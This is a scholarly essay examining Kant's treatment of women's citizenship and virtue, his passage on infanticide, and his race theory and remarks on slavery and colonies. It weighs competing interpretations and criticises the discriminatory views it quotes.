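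Kant's examples of active and passive citizens mostly come in pairs. The woodcutter he hires to work in his yard is passive. The blacksmith in India who carries his hammer, anvil and bellows from house to house is also passive, but the European blacksmith is active because he makes things and puts them up for sale. A private tutor is passive and a schoolteacher active. In his 1793 essay "Theory and Practice", Kant had drawn the line between people who sell a product and people who let others use their powers. A barber only performs a service, while a wig-maker produces a wig that belongs to him until the customer pays, even if the customer supplied the hair. Kant admits in a footnote that it is "somewhat difficult to determine" what makes someone his own master (8:295).

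Davies argues that the criterion is whether people need a private person's permission or orders to earn their living. Many readers take it to be economic, but he shows that this does not fit the examples, since an Indian blacksmith in great demand can drop any customer he dislikes, while a European one still starves if nobody buys. State employees don't depend on a private person in this way, because the state is supposed to express everyone's will. A man whom the state pays to clean its offices would therefore have a vote, while a professional basketball player, who has to obey a coach, would not. Kant would also have failed this test in his twenties, when he worked as a private tutor.

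Kant never says why people under private orders should not vote. Some commentators think he doubted whether such people could make up their own minds, but Davies replies that a tutor may be better educated than his employer. Davies thinks Kant more likely feared corruption, because people who need a master's favour may vote for a private interest. He grants that this does not justify excluding all of them from all lawmaking. A wig-maker with one rich customer might be just as easy to pressure. Still, Kant addresses a real question about whether someone can vote freely while another person controls his livelihood, and his answer depends on live-in service, which has since become rare. The exclusion is also meant to be temporary in any one life. Kant insists that the laws must allow anyone to work his way up from the passive condition to the active one (6:315), as when an apprentice becomes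 a master craftsman or a footman saves his wages and opens a shop.

Kant gives women no way to qualify for the vote. He lists "all women" as passive citizens, whether or not they live under somebody's direction. He is more explicit in "Theory and Practice", where he says that a voter must be his own master and must also have the "natural" quality of not being a child or a woman. A widow who made wigs and sold them from her own shop would be doing exactly what qualifies the wig-maker, but she would still have no vote. Unlike a child, she could never outgrow her disqualification. In the same essay Kant argues that no subject's birth should keep him from a rank that his talent, industry and luck could earn him (8:292), but he does not consider that people are also born male or female.

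Davies notices that the 1797 passage no longer makes being male a separate requirement. Women appear there only as examples of dependent people, and he concludes that they would qualify once we give up Kant's false belief that they naturally depend on men. This seems right about the theory, because the criterion of self-sufficiency does not itself exclude women, and Kant needed an additional premise to exclude them all. That does not show he was open to revising the premise. His younger contemporary Fichte allowed an unmarried woman to manage her own affairs, but, as Davies says, Kant probably assumed that a father or brother would manage them for her.

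Varden goes further and argues that Kant himself allowed women a right to become active citizens by showing that they are capable of scholarship and public affairs. Kant says that "anyone" can work his way up, and in her view he would have contradicted himself within two paragraphs if he had meant only men. Jordan Pascoe, in *Kant's Theory of Labour*, is more cautious and writes that workers "(and, perhaps, women)" may rise in this way. The "perhaps" is about as much as the text supports. Kant had written four years earlier that being a woman was in itself a disqualification, and he never took it back. Varden's proposal also gives women a harder route than men, since a barber can gain the vote by becoming a wigmaker, without showing any capacity for public affairs.

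Her better evidence is Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), which urges people to think without a guardian's direction. Kant writes that most people, "including the entire fair sex", consider this step dangerous, and he blames the guardians as well as the laziness of their wards. The guardians have "made their domesticated animals dumb", kept them from taking a step outside the walking cart, and then warned them of the danger of walking alone. This is a good explanation, without any appeal to women's nature, of why they might have seemed unfit for public life in 1784. Sabourin (2019) argues in *Can She Think For Herself?* that Kant regarded women as fully rational and excluded them from enlightenment because of their civil status. But that status rested partly on the husband's authority, which Kant justified by appealing to nature. He had described how guardians produce the incapacity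 they then cite to justify their role, yet he still relied on that incapacity thirteen years later.

### Feminine virtue and learned women

Kant wrote about women's character long before he worked out his ethics. In *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764), he writes that a woman's virtue is beautiful and a man's noble. Women, he says, avoid evil because it is ugly, not because it is unjust, and they do only what they love to do: "Nothing of ought, nothing of must, nothing of obligation." He adds that he hardly believes "that the fair sex is capable of principles", and hopes this gives no offence, since principles are extremely rare in men too (2:231–232).

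Kant's 1764 description of feminine virtue was condescending but not damning, because he gave feeling a larger part in morality at the time. It became much worse after 1785, when he denied moral worth in the *Groundwork* to people who do the right thing only because they enjoy it. In the *Anthropology* of 1798, he still separates feminine from masculine virtue and gives each its own incentive. Kleingeld also observes that the qualities he assigns to men, such as courage, reappear in his moral theory as virtues that every human being should strive for, while the feminine qualities do not.

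His defenders reply that he never exempted women from the moral law. Mari Mikkola argues that he did not doubt their capacity for moral responsibility. Varden agrees, and thinks the remark about principles concerns brilliant scholarship, because the exceptional men Kant names nearby include Newton and Descartes. That reading is hard to believe, because the passage is about why women avoid evil. Mikkola also points to a sentence in the *Anthropology* that praises upright women for their character, which she takes to show women acting on principles. Kleingeld answers that Kant praises them for a character suited to their vocation in the household, and that his next examples, Milton and Socrates, are men who stood firm when their wives urged them to do something dishonourable. The defenders are right on the main point. Kant holds women responsible for what they do and applies the same moral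 law to them as to men, which makes it harder to see why they should need a guardian.

Kant also knew of women who did not fit his description. In the *Observations*, he mentions Anne Dacier, who translated Homer, and Émilie du Châtelet, who wrote on physics, and jokes that such a woman might as well have a beard (2:229–230). He told his students that he "would rather not deal with such women". In the *Anthropology*, he writes that scholarly women use their books like their watches, which they carry to be seen with even though the watches have usually stopped (7:307). He thus took women without learning as confirmation of his view of the sex and dismissed learned women as unnatural or pretending. Since no observation could count against a belief held in this way, it is hard to call it a conclusion from experience.

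### Maria von Herbert

Sabourin writes that Kant was notorious for refusing to discuss social or political matters with women, and that his reply to Maria von Herbert is one of the few exceptions in his letters. Herbert, a young woman from Klagenfurt in Austria who had read Kant closely, wrote to him in August 1791 that she had long kept something from a man she loved, and that he had stopped loving her when she told him the truth. She wanted to die, and although Kant's writings had kept her from suicide, the categorical imperative did not help her to go on living.

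Kant wrote Herbert a long and serious answer in the spring of 1792. He distinguished lying from holding something back, and asked her to examine whether she regretted the deception or only the confession that had lost her the man's love. If the man had loved her for her character, Kant told her, his love would return once he saw that her remorse was genuine, and if it did not return, it had been the kind that fades anyway. The answer was stern, but Kant was writing to someone who could judge herself by a principle, which he had once said he hardly believed any woman could do.

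Herbert wrote again in January 1793. She said that she felt empty, and that obeying the moral law had become too easy because she had no desires left to tempt her. She asked whether she might visit Kant to learn how he lived. Her letter raises a serious problem for a philosophy that so often treats inclination as something to overcome. Kant did not reply. A mutual acquaintance had meanwhile told him about an earlier love affair of hers, and in February he passed her letters on to Elisabeth Motherby, the daughter of a merchant friend, as a warning of what can happen to a young woman with an overheated imagination. Herbert wrote once more in 1794, and killed herself in 1803.

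The philosopher Rae Langton told this story in "Duty and Desolation" (1992). She argues that Kant began by reasoning with Herbert as a person and ended by treating her as a case, and that he used her as a means when he made her letters into a lesson for someone else. This charge is fair under the humanity formula, since Herbert had not agreed to that use and was very unlikely to. Kant may not have treated a despairing young man any better, as an ageing professor might not have known what to say to a suicidal stranger of either sex. But classing Herbert as an overwrought girl meant that he no longer had to answer her objection.

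### Hippel's alternative

Theodor von Hippel knew Kant well and, like him, lived in Königsberg. He trained as a lawyer, specialised in criminal justice and became the city's mayor at thirty-nine, according to UNC's *Theodor Gottlieb von Hippel (1741-1796)*. His anonymous book *On Marriage* (1774) at first took a fairly conventional view of wives, but he made it more egalitarian in the editions of the 1790s. In 1792 he published, also anonymously, a treatise on improving the civil status of women. Some readers suspected that Kant had written Hippel's books, and in December 1796, after Hippel's death, Kant publicly denied any part in them.

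In *On Improving the Status of Women*, von Hippel writes that anatomists have found no differences between men and women apart from the sexual ones, and that nobody has yet classified the powers of the mind well enough to find a difference there. To the objection that experience shows women to be frail, he answers that it shows this only of ladies of fashion, and that the young gentlemen of the same class are no sturdier. Country women, he points out, bind the sheaves at harvest and then go home to do the housework while the men rest. He also has an argument that does not depend on physical strength. Of reason he writes, "Wherever she is to be found, there resides humanity", and he thinks that men who deliberately undervalue this dignity in women sin against the divine spirit in themselves.

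This is close to the humanity formula, and Hippel drew the political conclusion that Kant did not. He wanted women to have a proper education and civil rights, and to work as doctors, judges and teachers. He also wanted spouses to share authority at home, and called the wife's supposed tacit consent to her husband's rule a "silent sin". Sabourin notes that Hippel criticised the French revolutionaries for proclaiming equality and leaving women out. He still shared some habits of his time, such as thinking that the sexes were made to complement each other and appealing to the intentions of Nature as confidently as Kant did. But he checked claims about women against the women he could see, including those working in the fields of East Prussia.

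Hippel was not alone. In 1791 the writer Emilie von Berlepsch, who still allowed husbands some authority, urged women to acquire *Selbstständigkeit*, the independence to trust their own judgement. Kant used the same word for the quality he thought voters needed and women lacked. Boomsma, in *Kant was a sexist*, reports Kleingeld's view that it is too easy to call Kant a product of his time when he had a friend like Hippel. She adds that when women wanted to debate the French Revolution with him, he changed the subject to cooking, "as though he didn't even want to know he might be wrong." The anecdote is weak evidence of his motive, but Hippel's book shows that an educated man in Königsberg could reach the opposite conclusion from similar principles.

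Sabourin argues that Kant's own account of marriage should have led him to give women the same civil status as men. She starts from his objection to morganatic marriage and points out that civil status is also a kind of rank. If the husband is an active citizen and the wife a passive one, they are as unequal as a prince and his morganatic wife, and Kant ought to reject their marriage for the same reason. He could avoid this only by making women and men civil equals. The argument is strong because it relies on a requirement that Kant himself stated and applied against the privileges of the nobility.

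It works less well for women who never married. There were many of them, because local laws often kept servants and the poor from marrying. Sabourin accepts that equality has to extend beyond marriage, and contrasts Kant's view that marriage requires a certain equality with Hippel's view that equality comes first and marriage must conform to it. Kant's own theory already supported Hippel's idea, since it gave an unmarried maid the innate right to be her own master.

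## The killing of a child born outside marriage

Most of the women whom German courts accused of killing their newborns were unmarried maids and milkmaids. An unmarried woman had to report her pregnancy to the authorities, who in many places then prosecuted her for fornication. They might fine her or drive her round the town on a cart, and the church could make her kneel at the altar and confess in public. If she hid the pregnancy and the child died, she was suspected of murder.

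Near the end of his discussion of punishment in the Doctrine of Right, Kant asks what the law should do with an unmarried mother who killed her newborn (6:335–337). The passage includes the remark that a child born outside marriage has "crept into the commonwealth (like prohibited goods)", so the commonwealth can ignore its existence and therefore its destruction. The remark is on Schwitzgebel's list, and Soble complains that Kant likens the child to "a stash of marijuana". But it is doubtful whether Kant was giving his own opinion.

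### A rare crime that everyone discussed

Timmermann (2022), in *The Quandary of Infanticide in Kant's 'Doctrine of Right'*, reports 220 to 300 official cases of infanticide a year in the Holy Roman Empire, which included most of Germany. That is about one for every 100,000 people, and if anything the number was falling. The mother usually knew the father well and had often slept with him on a promise of marriage, but the couple could not afford to start a family. She could leave the baby at a foundling home, where it might well die.

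The crime was rare, but Govedarica (2025), in *The Problem of Infanticide in The Metaphysics of Morals*, reports that it accounted for nearly half of all executions in eighteenth-century Prussia. Some German courts had the woman sewn into a sack with live animals and drowned, until beheading replaced this punishment during the century. Writers took up the subject in plays and stories, above all Goethe, who based Gretchen in *Faust* on a woman beheaded in Frankfurt in 1772.

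In 1780 a civil servant in Mannheim offered 100 ducats for the best essay on how to stop infanticide without encouraging fornication. He received 385 entries, nearly ten times the usual number for such a competition. One winner wanted to make the father marry the mother. Other writers proposed homes where women could give birth anonymously, or compulsory public baths for all women between 14 and 48. A criminal judge published his answer to the same question in 1782 as *Versuch über die Mittel wider den Kindermord* ("Essay on the Means against Child Murder"). He traced the crime to ignorance, obstacles to marriage and worry about making a living. He blamed some of the obstacles on serfdom and the large numbers of soldiers and monks.

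Few of these reformers wanted to spare the mother's life. Sabourin explains that most thought a severe punishment was all the more justified once the state had dealt with the causes. In 1765, for example, Frederick the Great of Prussia abolished church penances and other measures that shamed unmarried mothers, but he kept beheading as the penalty for those who killed their children.

### Honour and the death penalty

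Kant thought that a punishment should match the crime, and that only death matched murder. In the *Science of Right* (Hastie's translation), he imagines the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, or they will share in his guilt.

Kant then names two crimes that deserve death, though he doubts whether the law may impose it: a mother's killing of her illegitimate child and an officer's killing of a fellow soldier in a duel. He thinks both come from a sense of honour. An officer who ignored an insult would look like a coward. Frederick had written in 1749 that such a man would have to leave his regiment in disgrace and could not serve anywhere else in Europe. Frederick also discussed unmarried mothers in that treatise, and Kant may have got the idea of treating the two cases together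 from it.

In notes for an unfinished essay from the 1780s, Kant had already described a "point of honour", at which public opinion expects people to value their honour above their lives, so the threat of execution may not deter them. He thought that only two groups in Europe were in this position: unmarried women, whose reputation depended on chastity, and officers, whose reputation depended on courage. If one member failed, people thought worse of the whole group.

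The published passage continues with a plea for both offenders. No law can remove the mother's shame or the officer's, so they seem to be back in a "state of nature", a condition without laws or courts. The state may punish them, but not with death. The plea for the mother adds the argument about prohibited goods, which is that the law here is marriage, so a child born outside marriage is born outside the law and has no claim to its protection.

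Kant next says that penal justice is in a quandary. It can disregard an honour that is "no illusion" and be cruel, or it can withhold the punishment the crime deserves and be too indulgent. He concludes that the penalty for unlawful killing must remain death, but he blames legislation, "as long as it remains barbarous and undeveloped", for the gap between what honour drives people to do and what the law rightly demands. As a result, the state's justice becomes an injustice from the people's point of view.

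### Three readings

Most interpreters, including Julius Ebbinghaus, Annette Baier, David Sussman and Thomas Mertens, think that Kant wants lenience. On this reading, he accepts the plea, does not count the killing as murder and would give the mother a lighter sentence. Baier finds the argument cruel because Kant would spare the mother on the legal technicality that her victim did not count, and not out of concern for her. An obvious difficulty for this reading is the end of the passage, where Kant says that the death penalty remains.

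Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka try to account for the ending by reading the lenience as a temporary privilege. They think courts should spare the mother as long as barbaric attitudes make her execution unjust, and treat her like any other murderer once those attitudes have changed. Varden defends a similar view. German law later took roughly this course. The penal code of 1872 gave such mothers a lighter sentence than other killers, and Germany abolished the privilege in 1998, when having a child outside marriage no longer carried the same shame.

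A small minority holds that Kant allows no lenience. Johann Heinrich Tieftrunk said so in a commentary of 1798, a year after the book appeared, and Reinhard Brandt revived the view two centuries later. Timmermann, Sabourin and Govedarica have since defended it. The passage is so obscure that scholars also disagree about each other's readings of it. Timmermann counts Jennifer Uleman in this group, while Govedarica takes her to favour a lighter sentence.

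### Whose argument is it?

Timmermann argues, following Brandt, that Kant is speaking as counsel for the defence when he compares the child to prohibited goods. In the German text, a long dash separates Kant's introduction of the two crimes from the defence's plea. Two more dashes follow the plea, and then Kant asks what the law should be in these cases, which he would hardly need to do if he had just settled it. Hastie's translation omits the dashes, so its readers cannot see where the speaker might change. Kant also writes in the plea only that the mother and the officer "seem" to be in a state of nature.

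The plea also contradicts itself. If the mother and child really were in a state of nature, the state would have no authority to punish her, yet the plea would still allow it to punish her with something less than death. The plea has absurd consequences too. Sussman points out that a foreigner whom kidnappers had carried across the border would also have entered the state without permission, and Kant certainly did not think that people could kill him freely. Jeffrie Murphy asks why the child should ever become safe, since contraband does not become legal with time.

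Timmermann suggests that the opponent is Cesare Beccaria, the Italian reformer whose *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) argued against the death penalty. Beccaria held that nobody could have agreed, in a social contract, to give up his own life. Kant attacks this argument immediately before he turns to infanticide, calling it sophistry that comes from sentimental compassion. He answers that a criminal is punished because he chose to do something punishable, not because he agreed to the punishment. Beccaria had also written that a person defending his honour returns for a moment to the state of nature, which is the same claim as in the plea.

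Ten pages earlier, Kant had discussed children whose mothers abandon them out of poverty or shame. He says that the state may impose on its people the duty of "not knowingly letting them die", though he calls the children an unwelcome addition to the population (6:326–327). He suggests paying for foundling homes with a tax on wealthy older people who have never married, whom he considers partly to blame. Several German states had special rules for taxing confirmed bachelors, although the judge of 1782 dismissed penalties on the unmarried as a false remedy. Timmermann argues that if the state can tax its citizens to keep these children alive, it must also be able to protect them by punishing whoever kills them. Kant gives the state a right to raise the money but does not say that the child has a right to be saved. Still, he could not have written this passage if he thought the state could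 ignore such children.

### Evidence against Timmermann

The most awkward evidence comes from Kant's own notes. In the unfinished essay, which Timmermann dates to 1787, Kant writes that the mother's victim "ought not to exist according to civil laws", so that someone suffers violence, but not a citizen. This is essentially the argument about prohibited goods, and Kant seems to accept it. Timmermann concedes this in a footnote and concludes that Kant had changed his mind by 1797. He may have, but if he once accepted the argument, we can't assume that he was only repeating someone else's view in 1797.

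Beccaria is also a poor match for this part of the plea. He pitied women who had to choose between public shame and killing a newborn, who he thought could not feel the harm, but he did not say that the child was outside the law. Sabourin therefore proposes another opponent. In 1791 Margaretha von Kawatschinska, a Polish woman, appealed after being sentenced to death for killing two newborns. The prosecution said that she had robbed Prussia of two citizens, and her defence replied that children born out of wedlock were not citizens. Kant must have known of the case, because his friend Hippel was one of the judges and published a 134-page essay about it. The case explains the wording better than Beccaria does, but Kant cannot have first met the idea there if his notes date from 1787.

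The details of the text are less decisive than they look. The word "seems" applies to the state of nature, but the sentence about the child being outside the law is not qualified. When Kant returns to his own voice, he still takes the plea seriously, saying that it puts justice in a quandary and repeating that the honour at stake is real. Sabourin agrees that Kant rejects the plea's conclusion but does not deny that Kant found parts of it compelling.

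Some scholars still attribute the argument to Kant. In *Kant's Position on the Wide Right to Abortion*, Kahn reads the passage as showing that, for Kant, the state can lack the right to punish a killer even when the victim had a right to life. Kant did hold something like this about a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. The man does wrong, but the law cannot punish him, because no threat could frighten him more than drowning (6:235–236). Timmermann answers that the plea for the mother is for a lighter punishment rather than none. He adds that legislation can improve an unmarried mother's prospects but cannot make drowning less frightening.

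There is therefore strong evidence that Kant rejected lenience, since he explicitly states that the death penalty remains. It is less certain that he never accepted the comparison with prohibited goods himself. Most likely, he once found the argument persuasive and later presented it as a plea in order to reject its conclusion. Either way, quoting the comparison alone as Kant's view of illegitimate children reverses his verdict, because a few lines later he demands the same penalty for killing such a child as for any other murder.

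This reading makes Kant kinder to the child but harsher to the mother. Timmermann tries to soften the result by suggesting that by "barbarous" laws Kant could have meant church penances, public shaming and the torture that courts used to extract confessions. He suggests that Kant wanted the state to abolish them so that fewer women would be desperate enough to kill. This fits the views of reformers at the time, but Timmermann admits that Kant left no programme for reform. Kant also doesn't say what a judge should do in the meantime with a woman whom those laws had helped drive to the crime, and as the text stands, the judge has to condemn her.

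Apart from Beccaria, the main dissenter, Kant's contemporaries did not do much better on this point. Hippel thought courts should consider how much freedom of choice an offender had. He also thought better institutions could remove the poverty and fear of disgrace behind many of these crimes, but he upheld Kawatschinska's sentence. The journalist Marianne Ehrmann published a story in 1790 about a maid who kills her daughter to spare her the life of a woman, and who rages at the man who seduced her. Ehrmann did not question the execution either.

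### What Kant meant by a woman's honour

Kant also relied on beliefs about women that nobody has suggested he was attributing to an opponent. Before the first dash, he says both crimes arise from "true honor", which is a duty for each of the two groups. For the unmarried woman, this is the honour of her sex, and therefore chastity.

In his anthropology lectures of 1775–76, which Govedarica discusses, Kant had explained that chastity mattered so much because a husband wants to be sure that the children he supports are his own. He expected a woman who took a lover before marriage, when discovery could cost her a husband, to do so all the more afterwards, when any child would pass as her husband's. In a separate note he said that men who stray before marriage can be expected to improve. He also told his students that women have desires as strong as men's but must pretend to be cold, and that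 a woman should avoid even the appearance of misconduct, because her honour depends on what people say about her. He concluded that one must teach women morality entirely through honour and propriety, since honour is the only principle of which they are "eminently capable" (25:722).

Govedarica defends Kant by treating all this as practical advice. In her view, he was warning women about the risks they ran in a society that protected them only as wives. She argues that he did not think sex before marriage was morally wrong, because a moral duty would bind men as well. The lectures do contain a good deal of such advice, but Kant's ethics lectures condemn sex outside marriage for both partners, and in 1797 he calls the woman's honour a duty. His moral argument treats the man and the woman alike, so it cannot explain why only she loses her honour. He needs his generalisation about which sex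 reforms after the wedding to explain that, and he offers no evidence for it.

The emphasis on honour also gave Kant a distorted picture of the crime. Timmermann thinks he took it from the plays and poems of the period, in which an officer or nobleman seduces an innocent girl who then kills to save her good name. Many of the real women were servants who could not have fed a child. Kant knew that poverty played a part, because he mentions it when discussing foundlings, but he leaves it out when he asks how to punish the mother. He also leaves out the father, although in the notes from the 1780s he had written that the woman could recover her honour by marrying him.

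## Race, slavery and colonies

Kant never travelled far from Königsberg, so what he knew of Africa, India and America came from books by travellers, merchants and missionaries. He could not check these accounts against people he knew, as he could have done with what he wrote about women. He began lecturing on physical geography in 1756 and gave the course some forty-eight times, by the count in the Cambridge edition of *Of the different races of human beings*, his first essay on race. In 1772 he added a course on anthropology because the material had outgrown one semester. In these popular lectures and in three essays, he developed a theory of why people differ in colour. He also taught that the races differ in talent and that only whites can govern themselves, but these claims do not follow from the theory.

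### A theory of skin colour

The French naturalist Buffon explained skin colour by heat, in a text that Eze reprints in *Race and the Enlightenment* (1997). Buffon thought the people of Senegal were darkest because the east wind arrives on Africa's east coast cool from the sea and heats up as it crosses the continent. But he admitted that the people of Mexico and Peru did not look like Africans, though they also lived in the tropics. Mensch reports in *Kant and Forster on the Unity of Mankind* (2025) that in the late 1750s Kant was telling his students that Europeans do not turn black even after many years in the tropics. Climate seemed to matter, but something in the body had to fix the colour and pass it to the next generation.

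Kant published his theory of race in 1775 and expanded it in 1777. He held that all human beings descend from one stock, and that the first humans carried inborn seeds for several kinds of body. In his account, when a group lived in one region for many generations, the climate developed the seeds suited to that region. He thought this change was permanent, so the group's descendants kept their colour wherever they moved. Kant counted four races: white, black, yellow and copper-red. He included Arabs, Turks, Persians and North Africans in the white race, and Telos' *How White Is Kant's White Race, after All?* criticises scholars who equate that race with white Europeans.

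Kant took from Buffon the rule that two groups belong to one species if they can have fertile children together. Kant considered them different races if the children always blend the parents' features. By his account, a black and a white parent have children of intermediate colour, while a blond man and a dark-haired woman may have only blond children, so blonds are not a race. In the 1777 text, which appears in English in *Kant on the different human races*, he concludes that black and white people are two races but "clearly not different species of human beings". According to the website Theories of Race, he insisted on this again in his second essay, in 1785, and added that only skin colour is always inherited.

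This theory is wrong about biology, but it does not imply that any race is better than another. It is about ancestry and pigment, and a reader could accept all of it and still think that Africans and Europeans are equally intelligent.

### Ranking the races

Kant's low opinion of Africans predated his theory. In the *Observations* of 1764, the book in which he doubted that women were capable of principles, he repeated David Hume's challenge to name a single African who had shown talent. He concluded that black and white people differ as much in "the capacities of mind" as in colour (2:253). He then retold a traveller's story about an African carpenter who laughed at white men for indulging their wives and then complaining about them. Kant thought the remark might be worth considering, but wrote that the man was "completely black from head to foot", which he called clear proof that the remark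 was stupid (2:255).

The Scottish philosopher James Beattie, whose reply to Hume Eze also reprints, pointed out in 1770 that the British and French had been just as uncivilised two thousand years earlier. He added that nobody could judge the talents of a slave whose master kept him from learning anything. Kant, however, developed the insult into a systematic account of racial differences, which Lu-Adler (2022) summarises in *Kant and Slavery*. He taught that Native Americans lack any driving force and so acquire no culture. He described Africans as passionate and afraid of beatings, so that others can train them, but only for a "culture of slaves". He held that Indians can master the arts but not abstract concepts, and so cannot do science. Whites, he claimed, have every talent and are the only race that keeps progressing.

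Kant drew political conclusions from this ranking. In notes for his lectures in the 1780s, he wrote that Americans and Africans "cannot govern themselves" and therefore serve only as slaves (15:878). He thought Indians could not be magistrates, and in 1782 he told his students that India would be happier under a European ruler. In a 1784 essay on world history, he expected Europe to eventually give laws to the other continents (8:29). Kleingeld (2024), in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, finds the ranking in lecture notes from 1777–78 to 1793–94, a period in which Kant published all his main works on moral theory except the *Metaphysics of Morals*.

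Most of this evidence comes from students' notebooks. Govedarica and Smajević Roljić (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of the Kleingeld — Bernasconi Debate On Kant's Racism*, deny that Kant was a racist at all, and they begin by questioning these notes. They grant that many of the remarks are derogatory and false, but students did not take down Kant's exact words, and he often repeated travellers' claims without naming the source, so it is hard to tell his opinions from the travellers'. The lecture editor Werner Stark traced one notorious sentence about white superiority (9:316) to the man who edited Kant's geography in 1802. Govedarica and Smajević Roljić also quote a letter of 1779 in which Kant says that his moral descriptions of the races will "satisfy the taste" of people not interested in the physical side.

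These are good reasons not to rely on one sentence in one notebook, but they cast much less doubt on the ranking as a whole, which appears in notes from at least five courses over sixteen years. Kant also wrote it down in his own preparatory notes and published part of it in 1788. His letter doesn't weaken this evidence much either, because a lecturer who flatters his audience's prejudices is still teaching those prejudices. Mensch adds that Kant had many travel books to choose from and chose deliberately.

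The notes can still mislead about the tone of a remark. In 1777–78 a student recorded Kant's prediction that the native Americans would all disappear, "not through acts of murder, for that would be gruesome", but by dying out (25:840). The philosopher Robert Bernasconi takes this as a sign that Kant's view of human progress assumed the extinction of other races. Govedarica and Smajević Roljić read it as a prediction of what European conduct would cause. The passage does mention how much Europeans take from the Americans, but we cannot tell from a notebook whether Kant said this with regret.

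Some German scholars think the question is easy. Volker Gerhardt said in 2022 that a little more knowledge of Kant would settle it. Geismann argues that Kant's race theory was never inconsistent with his moral philosophy, because moral differences are not innate and so cannot belong to a race. This argument gives a fair account of the theory of colour, but it leaves out what Kant said about the capacity to work and to govern. López Flores (2025) replies in *¡Kant no es racista! ... ¿Kant no es racista?* ("Kant is not a racist! … Is Kant not a racist?") that more texts alone will not settle the matter. Kant's race essays had been available since his lifetime, yet few Kant scholars paid attention to the question until recent decades. The newly edited notebooks help, but the main English edition has none of the eight sets of geography notes printed in the German edition.

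### Slavery in the lectures

Kant mentioned slavery for decades without saying whether it was wrong. In his first essay on race, he remarked in a note that planters in the Dutch colony of Surinam used Native Americans as house slaves and Africans in the fields (2:438). In 1782, according to a student, he said that the Mandinka of West Africa were the "most desirable" slaves because they could work in heat "that no human being can endure". He added that buyers had to replace 20,000 of them a year in America, and that they had to be seized by force.

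Govedarica and Smajević Roljić reply that Kant was describing what slave owners did, not recommending it. They are right that a description is not an endorsement, but Kleingeld points out that Kant speaks from the buyer's position, telling his students which slaves "one prefers" and how many have to be bought. Kant also appears to contrast the slaves with human beings, though this may be the student's wording.

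Ten years later, he told his students about the Caribbean "Sugar Islands". He gave the number of Africans as 350,000 on the French part of St Domingo, where the slaves had been in revolt for a year by 1792, and 200,000 on Jamaica. He called such numbers the proper measure of wealth. Neither Europeans nor the original inhabitants could bear the labour, he said, and "only Negroes were created for it", before he moved on to the quality of the soil. This argument resembles his appeal to the purpose of the sexual drive, except that here the supposed purpose served the planters.

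In a geography lecture of the same year, Kant reportedly called the slave trade morally reprehensible, but added that it would have gone on without the Europeans. This is his earliest known moral criticism of the trade. He was still teaching the ranking when he made it, so he could evidently condemn the trade while thinking Africans inferior.

### Herder, Forster and the essay of 1788

Johann Gottfried Herder took notes in Kant's geography course in 1764. By 1785 he was a well-known writer and was publishing a long work on the history of humanity. In it he rejected the division of humanity into four or five races, because colours and peoples shade into one another. He told his readers that the African and the American were their brothers, whom they must not oppress, murder or rob. He also held that every people has its own kind of happiness, which nobody can measure by European standards.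 Herder had prejudices too. He thought nature had given Africans strong sensual pleasures in place of a finer intellect, but he didn't conclude that anyone should rule them.

Kant reviewed Herder's book in 1785, and Eze prints the review beside Herder's chapter on Africa. Kant argued against the idea that each people's happiness is enough. He imagined the Tahitians living idly and contentedly for thousands of centuries without meeting a more civilised nation, and asked why they should exist at all and whether happy sheep and cattle would not have done just as well on their island (8:65). Yet he noted in the same review that one can prove whatever one likes from travel reports, including that Africans and Americans are mentally inferior or that they are equal to everyone else (8:62). He therefore knew that the evidence for his ranking was unreliable.

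Georg Forster had seen some of these peoples while sailing the South Pacific with James Cook from 1772 to 1775. In 1786 he published a critique of Kant's theory. He doubted that race was a useful category for naturalists, and he thought that human groups might have arisen separately in different places. He objected that if seeds had developed once and for all to suit one climate, Providence had failed to foresee that people would move again. A separate origin for Africans might seem to invite worse treatment of them, and Forster thought that whites should act as guardians to black people, but he ended by attacking slavery. He asked whether the thought "that blacks are our brothers" had ever once made a slave driver lower his whip. He addressed the question to Kant, who had defended common descent for ten years.

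Kant replied to Forster early in 1788 in *On the use of teleological principles in philosophy*, his third and last essay on race, within months of the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He ignored the question about the whip. He answered Forster's objection about migration by saying that nature had fitted each race to its region to keep it there. As evidence, he claimed that Africans and Indians taken to colder countries never produced descendants fit to be farmers or manual labourers.

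In a footnote Kant supported this with a text by James Tobin, an English merchant and plantation owner. Tobin was arguing against James Ramsay, a clergyman who wanted to free the slaves and employ them as paid workers. Tobin said that among thousands of freed Africans in America and England, he knew of none who did what one could properly call labour, and that they gave up the trades they had practised as slaves to become hawkers, innkeepers, servants, fishermen or hunters. Kant inferred that people need an inborn "drive to activity" as well as the ability to work, and that Africans and Indians had inherited only as much of this drive as life in a warm country required. He said the drive changes as little as skin colour does (8:174).

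Govedarica and Smajević Roljić argue that Kant used Tobin only as a source of facts, that he put the idea in a footnote and that he never said the slaves should stay enslaved. On their reading, he says only that freed people did not want the work their masters had forced on them. But that would be an ordinary human reaction, with no need for an inherited drive to explain it, and Kant does not consider this explanation. His argument can support slavery even if he did not approve of it, because he presents a slave owner's claim about Africans as a fact of nature.

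Kant also had access to the opposing argument. Lu-Adler notes that he read Tobin in a 1786 collection by the geographer Matthias Sprengel, who wanted Germans to learn about abolitionism and printed shortened translations of both Tobin and Ramsay. Kant called Tobin "a knowledgeable man" and built on his testimony, three years after warning that such reports could prove anything. In 1787 Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, whom slavers had taken from West Africa as a boy, published a book in London that answered Tobin's arguments in detail.

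The same essay contains Kant's clearest published ranking of races. He says that Native Americans are too weak for hard labour and "incapable of any culture", and he ranks them far below even Africans, whom he places lowest among the other races (8:176). He offers this as a sign that their ancestors had moved on before fully adapting to any climate. The theory of seeds does not imply that some races are inferior, but by 1788 Kant was using their supposed inferiority as evidence for it.

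### The attack on colonial conquest

Seven years later, Kant wrote about the colonies in a very different tone. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war for good, he attacks the "injustice" of European trading states, which treat visiting foreign peoples as the same as conquering them. He says that when they discovered America, the African countries and the Cape, they treated these places as belonging to nobody because they "counted the inhabitants as nothing". In India they brought in troops under the pretext of setting up trading posts, then oppressed the people and stirred up wars and famine (8:358–359). He calls the Sugar Islands the home of the cruellest and most calculated slavery.

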